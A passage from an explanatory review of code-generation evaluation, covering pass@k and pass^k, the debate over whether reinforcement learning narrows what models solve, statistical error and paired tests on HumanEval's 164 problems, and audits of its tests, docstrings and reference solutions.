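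This study did not include HumanEval, which has 164 problems, compared with 30 in the simulation. With the same number of trials, HumanEval's average would have less than half the sampling noise if its problems were similarly variable. The figure of 199 trials doesn't apply to HumanEval, but the advice to rank models by pass@1 when samples are scarce probably does.

### Replaying one success, and succeeding every time

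Researchers now also use pass@k for AI agents, including those that operate a computer by clicking and typing. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argue that it is unsuitable for such agents. They consider a benchmark where each task always starts from the same screen and the same actions always have the same effect. Someone could run an agent k times on each task, save one successful sequence of actions if there is one, and write a script that replays it without looking at the screen. If the agent succeeds on a single run with probability p, the chance of having a success to save is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the replay then always works. The script's expected success rate therefore equals the agent's pass@k.

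They built such a replay script, about one megabyte in size, from a frontier model's successful runs.

| Benchmark | Frontier model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

Their own benchmark, DigiWorld, varies the data, appearance and starting state of each app, so the saved clicks land in the wrong places.

The same equation holds for HumanEval, where a file of saved passing programs would also score pass@k. But a correct program works on new inputs, so the user only has to find it once, whereas a saved series of clicks may be useless when the screen changes. D'Oro and colleagues add that a failed program leaves the problem as it was, but a failed agent may already have changed the files or settings it was working on.

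For such tasks, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is often a more relevant measure. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to customers. For a problem with success rate p, pass^k equals p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c passes in n samples is C(c, k)/C(n, k). With two passes in five samples, only one of the ten possible pairs contains two successes, so pass^2 is 0.10, while pass@2 is 0.70. At k = 8, the two measures are equal for the first of the two imaginary models described earlier and very far apart for the second.

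| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the problems | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 40% chance on every problem | 40% | 98.3% | 0.07% |

Milletarì and Kundu compared all three measures on a real model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement learning. They used 507 business tasks in five areas, such as booking and retail. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the area. At k = 5 and k = 20, they found no statistically significant difference in pass@k, while the estimates of pass^k went up. The trained model seems to have become more consistent on tasks it could already do, without solving many new ones.

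### Whether large-k scores show what a model can do

Pass@k is useful even without a selector because it measures how many problems a model can solve with repeated sampling, including those it solves too rarely to affect pass@1. Since 2025, researchers have used it this way to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

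Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve the same ones more often. Either would raise pass@1, so they compared models before and after training at much larger k. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the originals overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. They found the same trend in code, on HumanEval+ (HumanEval's problems with many more tests) and two other benchmarks, though the starting model for the code tests was already instruction-tuned rather than a raw base model.

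Training makes a model's samples less varied, so sampling both models at a temperature of 0.6 could have explained the result. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Other teams found similar patterns. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison on two smaller Qwen models and again found higher accuracy without higher pass@k at large k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared six pairs of models and found that the trained models still solved roughly 93% to 99% of the problems that the base models could solve, but solved too few new ones to make up for the losses. On AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model scored 93.3% and the trained model 83.3%.

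That last comparison is weak evidence about reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@8192 of 99.97% and beat both models. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) argues more generally that when answers are short, pass@k increasingly rewards lucky guesses as k grows. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. The score of a model that relies on guessing falls quickly as τ rises.

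Yue and colleagues had anticipated that some correct answers might be guesses, so they read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 very hard questions that the base model answered correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024 the count was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's successes at the values of k tested. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) is more favourable to training. It counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than its base model. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how reliable those judgments are.

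Guessing is a smaller concern for code. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests by luck, which is plausible for most functions if the tests are thorough. With weak tests, a larger k makes it more likely that at least one faulty program will pass.

In a different reply, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the fall in pass@k but dispute what it means. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain this by the shape of the pass@k curve. If the model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so further training on that problem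 can't raise it but can make the model's answers less varied.

One success in eight attempts is not enough to treat a problem as settled. If a model has a 0.005 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 4% of the time, but its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%. Still, the argument works for most problems that the model solves regularly.

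They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of others went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model with a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Their experiment in training only on problems with no success in eight attempts is more convincing, because it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Reinforcement learning can evidently expand the range of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, even if the standard method often reduces it.

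*Table-R1* (2025) reports gains from ordinary training at every k up to 32 on two sets of questions about tables. The base model might still overtake the trained one at a larger k. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile reports that training shrinks a model's reasoning capability with reports that it expands it, using a two-stage account of training.

The word "boundary", used throughout this dispute, implies a firmer limit than pass@k can establish. A model that fails a problem 256 times may solve it on the next attempt, with a different prompt or after more training. Milletarì and Kundu state that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds how well that model could perform after training.

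## Statistical error with 164 problems

Chance affects a HumanEval score in two ways. The model's samples may be unusually good or bad, and the 164 problems that OpenAI's staff wrote may happen to suit the model. Drawing more samples per problem shrinks the sampling error towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of problems.

### Separating the two errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The quantity of interest is then the model's average success rate over that population. If the model has success rate pᵢ on problem i, and the evaluator draws n samples for each of N problems, the variance of the pass@1 score is

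[variance of pᵢ between problems + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n] / N

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from sampling. Only the second contains n. As *Beyond the Singular* (2025) notes in a similar analysis, both terms shrink when the benchmark has more problems.

With one sample per problem, the terms in brackets add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. This holds no matter how difficulty varies between problems, because the average of pᵢ² cancels between the two terms. The standard error of the score is therefore √(p(1 − p)/N). For HumanEval, with N = 164, this gives the following values.

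| Success rate | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 points | ±7.7 points |
| 90% | 2.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| 95% | 1.7 points | ±3.3 points |

The benefit of extra samples depends on how much success rates vary between problems. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between problems is 1/12 and the average sampling variance is 1/6. For 164 problems, these variances give the standard errors below, in percentage points. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared components, so the components don't add up to it.

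| Samples per problem | From sampling | From the choice of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Drawing more samples per problem reduces the error in pass@1, but most of the reduction comes from the first ten. With the 200 that Chen and colleagues drew for Codex, nearly all the remaining error comes from the choice of problems.

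Greedy decoding makes every pᵢ either 0 or 1, which removes the sampling term but raises the variance between problems to p(1 − p). The total variance is the same as for one random sample per problem at the same average score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can replace error that more samples would have removed with error that they can't.

Running the whole benchmark several times doesn't reveal the error from the choice of problems, because every run uses the same ones. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs and warns against using them to judge whether two models differ. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) compares two models by running all of HumanEval repeatedly and applying a significance test to the run scores. This can establish that one model does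 better on these 164 problems, but with enough runs, even a consistent average advantage of less than one problem would become statistically significant.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured a related kind of noise by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' HumanEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.11 points, averaged over the course of training. The 95% margin on a single model's score averaged 3.98 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.0. The spread between the models was smaller partly because all ten faced the same problems. That spread is more relevant to a developer checking whether a change in training data had a larger effect than a new random start would, but it gives little indication of how the models would do on other problems.

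Madaan and colleagues also tried a continuous measure, based on the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. On HumanEval it tracked progress through training more steadily than pass@1 did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.79. Developers can use it to monitor training, but as a measure of coding ability it has the same weakness as exact match and BLEU, because it relies on a reference solution and doesn't test whether the model's code works.

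### Comparing two models problem by problem

Two models tested on HumanEval attempt the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each problem, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The simplest method, which combines the models' separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), is right if the models took different tests, but it doesn't account for this cancellation.

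Suppose that model A solves 150 problems and model B solves 144, with one sample per problem.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 138 | 12 |
| A fails | 6 | 8 |

A leads by six problems, or 3.7 percentage points. The difference between the two models' scores is +1 on 12 problems, −1 on six and 0 on the other 146. Its variance per problem is 18/164 − (6/164)² = 0.108, so the paired standard error is √(0.108/164), or about 2.6 points. The unpaired formula gives 3.4 points. Even with pairing, the lead is 1.4 standard errors, and an approximate 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 8.7 points.

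An exact sign test needs no normal approximation. It ignores the 146 problems on which the models agree and calculates how often 18 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6. Of the 262,144 possible sequences, 31,180 have 12 or more heads, and as many have 12 or more tails. The two-sided p-value is therefore 62,360/262,144, or about 0.24, which means that if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

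McNemar's test is a common approximation to the exact sign test. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare results on the 164 HumanEval+ problems under different prompt instructions. If b is the number of problems that only one side solved and c the number that only the other solved, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). In the example this is 36/18 = 2, which gives a p-value of 0.16 instead of the exact 0.24. The approximation can change whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a pair of models on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, for which McNemar's test gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. With as few disagreements as HumanEval often produces, the exact test is the better choice.

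Under the exact test, if the two models' results differ on m problems and A solves all of them, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^m, which is 0.0625 for five problems and 0.031 for six. With one sample per problem, A therefore needs a lead of at least six problems (3.7 points) to reach p < 0.05. A lead of six is enough only if B solves no problem that A fails, and the required lead grows as the models' results differ on more problems.

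| Problems on which the models disagree | Least uneven split with p < 0.05 | Lead | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.7 points | 0.031 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 4.9 points | 0.039 |
| 18 | 14–4 | 6.1 points | 0.031 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 7.3 points | 0.043 |
| 60 | 39–21 | 11.0 points | 0.027 |

To run this test, an outsider needs each model's result on every problem. Two published averages don't show how often the models disagreed, so a lead of 150 problems solved to 144 could be statistically significant or not.

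### How large a gap HumanEval can detect

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025; revised 2026) estimates how much pairing and repeated sampling reduce statistical error on HumanEval for typical pairs of models that score around 50%.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many samples | 4 points | 8 points |
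| Paired, one sample per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The figures are rounded, and the 12 in the first row is about 11 before rounding. The gaps are smaller at higher scores. At 90%, the formulas give about 6.5 points unpaired and 4.6 paired with one sample per problem. At 95%, the paired figure falls to 3.3, which is below the exact test's six-problem minimum, so the approximation already understates the gap needed.

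Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different errors. Pairing cancels most of the error from the choice of problems, since models of similar overall ability tend to fail the same problems. The remaining error is mostly sampling error, which averaging reduces. For example, if the choice of problems contributes 1.5 points to a paired standard error of 4, drawing ten samples per problem from each model lowers the total to about 1.9.

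Wang also found that, with one sample per problem, the paired standard error for two models of similar ability is usually close to the standard error of either score alone, which gives readers a rough check when a paper publishes only averages. The explanation assumes that both models have the same success rate pᵢ on each problem, and that these rates follow a U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most problems are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. The difference between the models on problem i then has variance 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages to exactly p(1 − p) over the distribution. In the worked example, the two models average 89.6%, so the rule gives a paired standard error of 2.4 points, while the actual value is 2.6.

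Published error bars are often wider than necessary because they don't use pairing. Wang cites Meta's Llama 3 report, which gives 95% margins of around 7 points for HumanEval. Without pairing, two such scores must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and many comparisons in the report have smaller gaps. Many papers report no uncertainty. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

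The thresholds in Wang's table also make HumanEval look more sensitive than it is. If the true gap equals the threshold, chance will push the measured gap below it about half the time. Researchers usually aim for an 80% probability of detecting a true gap, called 80% power, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. The paired threshold of 8 points then becomes about 11, and the range of 2 to 4 points becomes roughly 3 to 6.

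Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a benchmark needs. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

where V is the variance of the paired difference on one question. Miller sets V to 1/9 and finds that detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 questions, and so recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation contains a slip. It assumes evenly spread success rates with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes V equal to 1/12, and the answer should be about 727.

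The recommendation still applies to HumanEval with one sample per problem. In the worked example V was 0.108, very close to 1/9, so detecting a 3-point gap between models like A and B would take about 950 problems. Detecting their actual gap of 3.7 points would take about 640, nearly four times as many as HumanEval has. With 164 problems the power is only about 30%, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

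Averaging over many samples can also reveal differences too small to matter. Wang imagines two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough samples, this difference becomes statistically significant, but whether it matters is a separate judgement.

### Measurements from thousands of model pairs

*Eval-Arena*, a 2024 project by Wang and 11 co-authors, applied the sign test to thousands of pairs of models on 17 benchmarks and benchmark variants. The models included the Claude 3 and CodeGen2 series, so the results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The table compares HumanEval and HumanEval+ with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

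| Column | Meaning | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | Number of problems | 164 | 164 | 14,042 |
| p5_min | Smallest gap that had p < 0.05 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| p5_max | Largest gap that had p > 0.05 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| no_solve | Problems that no model solved | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| tau- | Problems on which better models tended to do worse | 1.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
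| sig_noise | Median signal-to-noise ratio for a doubling of model size | 1.12 | 0.50 | 13.24 |

On HumanEval, no gap between two models below 4.9 points was significant, and every gap above 9.8 points was. Between those limits, significance depended on the number of problems that only one of the two models solved. A lead of eight problems (4.9 points) is significant on the exact test only if there are 12 or fewer such problems, while a lead of 16 (9.8 points) is significant unless there are 60 or more. With thousands of pairs compared, some gaps near the lower limit will have been significant by chance, so that limit (p5_min) is a poor threshold for judging a single result. On MMLU, the two limits are almost the same.

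Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena* page, which reproduces the project's own description, defines the signal-to-noise ratio using pairs of larger and smaller models from the same series, with sizes between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The ratio is the difference in accuracy divided by the standard deviation of that difference, scaled to a single doubling in size. HumanEval's ratio was 1.12, so a typical doubling improved the score by little more than one standard deviation of the noise, which is not enough for statistical significance. Two doublings would give a ratio of about 2.2 if the gains added up evenly. On MMLU, the ratio for one doubling was 13.

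Most of this difference is due to size. Signal-to-noise grows with the square root of the number of problems, and MMLU has 86 times as many, so a HumanEval of MMLU's size would have a ratio of about 10. MBPP, another set of short Python problems, had a higher ratio than HumanEval, 1.98 from 378 problems, although the project describes MBPP's problems as lower in quality.

The ratio of 0.50 for HumanEval+ is not enough to show that its stricter tests made the benchmark noisier, because the ratio is a median over model series and the project found no measurable effect of better data at the same size. The safer conclusion is that better tests did not make up for having only 164 problems. On HumanEval+, some larger models in the Claude 3 and CodeGen2 series scored below smaller ones, which is unsurprising at this level of noise.

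Combining several benchmarks can recover some of the lost precision. Wang suggests dividing the gap between two models on each benchmark by its standard error to get a z-score, then adding the z-scores and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Three leads of 1.4 standard errors on independent benchmarks combine to a z-score of 2.4, which is significant even though none of the leads is on its own. Averaging the scores is a bad alternative because noise from a small benchmark can hide a real difference on a large one.

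### Intervals for scores near 100%

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that chance errors follow a normal curve. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated models with true success rates anywhere from 0 to 1 and checked how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage for bootstrap intervals was also below 95%.

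Wang is less strict and considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions. The disagreement matters mainly near 100%, where many HumanEval scores now lie. For scores in the middle of the range, coverage of 93% or 94% is close enough to 95% for most purposes.

The standard error uses the measured score in place of the true success rate. As the score approaches 100%, the estimated error shrinks towards zero, and a model that solves all 164 problems gets an interval of zero width. If a model solves 161, 162 or 163 problems, the upper limit goes above 100%. When failures are rare, their number also has a lopsided distribution. A model with a true success rate of 97.5% should fail about four problems, but it has an 8% chance of failing none or only one. In those cases the interval is so narrow that it lies entirely above 97.5%. At this success rate, the nominal 95% interval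 contains the true rate only 91.5% of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always too high.

The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, avoids this by asking which true success rates are compatible with the score, using the standard error that each of those rates would imply. With z = 1.96 and a measured score of p, its limits are

[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

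With 164 problems and a true success rate of 97.5%, the interval contains the true rate 96% of the time. The next table compares intervals for a model that solves 160 of the 164 problems, a score of 97.6%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 95.2% to 99.9% |
| Wilson | 93.9% to 99.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 93.9% to 99.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 93.9% to 99.3% |

The Bayesian interval comes from Beta(161, 5), the posterior distribution for a uniform prior after 160 successes and four failures. Clopper–Pearson is an exact method that guarantees at least 95% coverage, and its intervals are usually wider than necessary. All three alternatives put the lower limit more than a percentage point below that of the normal interval. For a perfect score, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%.

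The table assumes one sample per problem. When pass@k is estimated from many samples per problem, the 164 results are fractions, so these methods for counts don't apply directly. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical Bayesian model and are unsure how best to construct a conventional interval. Miller's general formula gives a simple interval based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 164 per-problem estimates divided by √164. This includes both kinds of error, but it too relies on the normal approximation and becomes unreliable near 100%.

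Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which a p-value does not. In the worked example, if all values for A's chance of winning a disagreement are equally likely beforehand, a 12–6 split makes it about 92% probable that A wins more often than B. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.24. The result is reason enough to choose A if one model has to be chosen today, but it is too weak to publish as an established difference.

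### Whether the problems are a random draw

OpenAI's staff wrote the 164 problems by hand, and there was no list of possible Python problems to draw from. Yet all these calculations, except those that concern only sampling, treat the problems as a random draw from a larger population. Non-random selection is normal for benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that only 7.0% relied exclusively on random sampling, while 12.3% used only readily available datasets.

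The formulas can therefore be wrong in either direction. They assume that the problems are independent, but some HumanEval problems resemble each other. Several involve prime numbers, and two ask for a function that unscrambles text. A model that is weak on one of these may also be weak on similar ones. Miller shows that on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the groups. HumanEval's groups are looser. If its problems fell into groups of four with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the variance would rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the 164 problems would provide as much information as about 102 independent ones.

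On the other hand, authors who deliberately cover a range of topics and difficulties can produce a more balanced set than a random draw would, in which case the formulas overstate the error. Neither correction is easy to make for HumanEval, because the dataset doesn't record each problem's author or topic.

One could conclude that the error from the choice of problems is meaningless for HumanEval and should be left out, because the list is fixed and every model is tested on all of it. A model that solves 150 problems has solved more than one that solves 144. Statistics for finite populations support this view. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of how to shrink benchmarks, treats the full benchmark as the population, so the error from choosing items falls to zero once all of them are used. Wang accepts the argument when the list itself is the goal, as with a driving theory test whose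 questions are public.

But hardly anyone needs a program for these particular 164 tasks. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the aim of a benchmark as estimating performance on tasks similar to the ones it contains. Chen and colleagues likewise offered HumanEval as a measure of how well models write standalone functions from docstrings, including functions outside the benchmark. A lead that would probably disappear with another 164 problems of the same kind does not support the claim that one model is better at writing such functions.

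Psychologists have called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy since the 1970s. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies it to language models and retells a thought experiment that Herbert Clark used in 1973. Two researchers want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and to verbs. Each picks a random set of words and tests many participants. They get opposite results, both statistically significant, because each result holds only for the words in that researcher's set. Recruiting more participants would make both researchers more confident without settling the question. Similarly, drawing more samples per HumanEval problem doesn't show whether a result holds for other problems.

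The errors to count therefore depend on the claim. A developer checking whether a new version of a model still solves the same 164 problems needs to count only the error from sampling the model's outputs. Anyone who uses the score to claim that one model writes better Python functions also has to count the error from the choice of problems, and should treat the standard error as a rough minimum. It covers only chance variation among similar problems, not the possibility that the kind of problem in HumanEval differs from the functions programmers need.

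## Audits of the tests, problem statements and reference solutions

HumanEval's tests can accept an incorrect program, which raises a model's score, or reject a correct one, which lowers it. Auditors have found examples of both errors, but far more evidence of incorrect programs that pass.

### A wrong program that passes

HumanEval/58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a ChatGPT program that gets this wrong but passes all the tests. The program converts its list of common elements to a set in the return statement, and a Python set doesn't preserve order.

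In three of the tests, the correct answers are an empty list, `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`. Python's standard implementation places small whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder when divided by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order. Liu and colleagues added a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. The number 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes out before 1 and 6, so the program returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

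### How many tests HumanEval has

Chen and colleagues gave an average of 7.7 original tests per problem, while Liu and colleagues counted 9.6. Four problems account for most of the gap. One of them, `add`, asks for the sum of two numbers, and its test code loops over about 100 random inputs. Without these four problems, Liu and colleagues' average falls to 7.3 and their maximum falls from 105 to 26.

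In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) counted the assert statements in the test code instead and found 1,325, or about 8.1 per problem. Both teams report a median of seven. But 34 problems have fewer than five asserts, and at least one has only one.

### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates tests automatically, and used it to produce HumanEval+. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

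1. ChatGPT receives a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and proposes new inputs that might expose bugs. Three prompts yield about 30 of these "seed" inputs per problem. A language model is useful here because some functions need input with a particular structure, such as a palindrome, which random generation would rarely produce.
2. EvalPlus picks a seed at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, repeats or removes part of a string, or replaces an item in a list. The result joins the pool and can change again. This step aims for 1,000 further inputs per problem within an hour.
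3. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote contracts, which are conditions that valid input must meet, such as `assert n > 0`. EvalPlus discards any input that breaks one.
4. The model's program and the reference solution both run on every remaining input, and EvalPlus compares their outputs. They must match exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimal numbers.

Running hundreds of tests per problem takes time, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set that would catch nearly as many errors. They tried three criteria for keeping a test: whether it reached a new branch of the reference solution, whether it caught a bug they had planted in the reference solution, and whether it caught a wrong program written by a model other than the one being evaluated.

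| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus tests that reach every branch | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus tests that catch planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus tests that catch other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Plus tests chosen by all three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% |

The full set rejected 20 GPT-4 programs that had passed HumanEval. The set of 16 rejected 17 of them, with only six or seven extra tests per problem. Tests chosen for branch coverage, a common measure of test thoroughness, caught only four. In the ChatGPT program for HumanEval/58, for example, a single test can run the faulty return statement without exposing the error.

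### What the added tests did to scores in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both versions, and nearly all the scores fell. These are some of the results with greedy decoding.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
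| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 |

The paper's abstract reports larger drops, of up to 19.3–28.9% depending on k, but these are relative. With greedy decoding, the largest relative drop was 23.1%, for InCoder 6.7B, which lost six of the 26 problems it had solved. No model lost more percentage points than GPT-4, which lost 12.2.

Liu and colleagues also concluded that weak tests had led to some models being ranked wrongly. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval and led it by 1.2 points on HumanEval+, but that is a difference of two problems, which is too small to be statistically significant. The lead also depends on greedy decoding. When they estimated pass@1 from random samples, ChatGPT led by about eight points on both versions. In two of their other examples, SantaCoder overtook InCoder 6.7B and Vicuna 7B overtook InCoder 1.3B, each finishing one problem ahead.

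The evidence is better for Phind-CodeLlama, which with greedy decoding went from three problems behind ChatGPT on HumanEval to six ahead on HumanEval+. With random samples it led on both versions, by 2.2 points on HumanEval and 4.5 on HumanEval+. The added tests therefore improved its position relative to ChatGPT under both methods. Weak tests probably inflated some models' scores more than others', but these results don't establish a new ranking.

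### Faulty reference solutions

EvalPlus treats the reference solution's output as the right answer, so Liu and colleagues first rewrote all 164 reference solutions and compared them with the originals. They found defects in 18 originals, or 11%. Ten had logic errors, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

HumanEval/124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid, has one of the references with wrong logic. It contains this line, after which the function returns `False`:

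`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:`

The line should reject day 31 in the four months that have 30 days, but Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the list of months applies only to the check for days below 1. The check for days above 30 applies to every month, and the function rejects 31 December 1999. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` corrects the line. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the error.

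A faulty reference solution doesn't by itself cause a correct program to fail, because most HumanEval tests compare the program's output with an answer written into the test, not with the reference's output. A correct date function passes because the tests use only dates that the faulty reference also gets right. The faulty reference is therefore another example of a wrong program that the tests accept.

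A faulty reference solution becomes harmful when someone uses it to compute the expected outputs for new tests, because correct programs can then fail. Koohestani and colleagues write that the versions of HumanEval with added tests used the original, incorrect solutions this way. That criticism doesn't fit HumanEval+ as Liu and colleagues describe it, because they replaced the original solutions before computing the expected outputs.

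### Docstrings that mislead

A vague or mistaken docstring can lower a model's score, unlike a weak test, which can raise it. The model may write a sound program for a reasonable reading of the task and fail because the tests assume a different one.

Some of HumanEval's docstrings are wrong. Koohestani and colleagues point to HumanEval/47, whose docstring gives 15 as the median of `[-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]`. The median is 8, halfway between 6 and 10, so a model must ignore the example to write a correct function. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) lists other faults: four prompts have no examples, the examples in HumanEval/81 and HumanEval/149 don't match the function's signature, and HumanEval/64 still begins with a note headed "FIX" that asks for more test cases.

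*HumanEvalComm* (2024), by contrast, reports that a manual check of all 164 descriptions found none that was ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The study needed clear originals because it tested whether models would ask questions when the descriptions were deliberately made unclear. But the median example is inconsistent with the description beside it, so the finding is wrong for at least one problem.

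Most of the untidiness in the prompts seems to have little effect on pass rates. Thureck and colleagues put all the prompts into consistent formats without correcting the wording, and ran GPT-4o ten times on each. Its average pass rate was 88.6% with the original prompts and between 87.3% and 90.1% with the reformatted ones. When they had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the docstrings to make them clearer, the pass rate fell to 74.8%, evidently because the rewriting introduced more problems than it removed.

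Tests that no reasonable program can pass must also be rare. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models one attempt at each problem. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only two of the 164, and HumanEval/132 was the only problem that all six failed. At least one model therefore passed the tests for each of the other 163 problems, though some models' training data may have included the intended interpretation of a problem.

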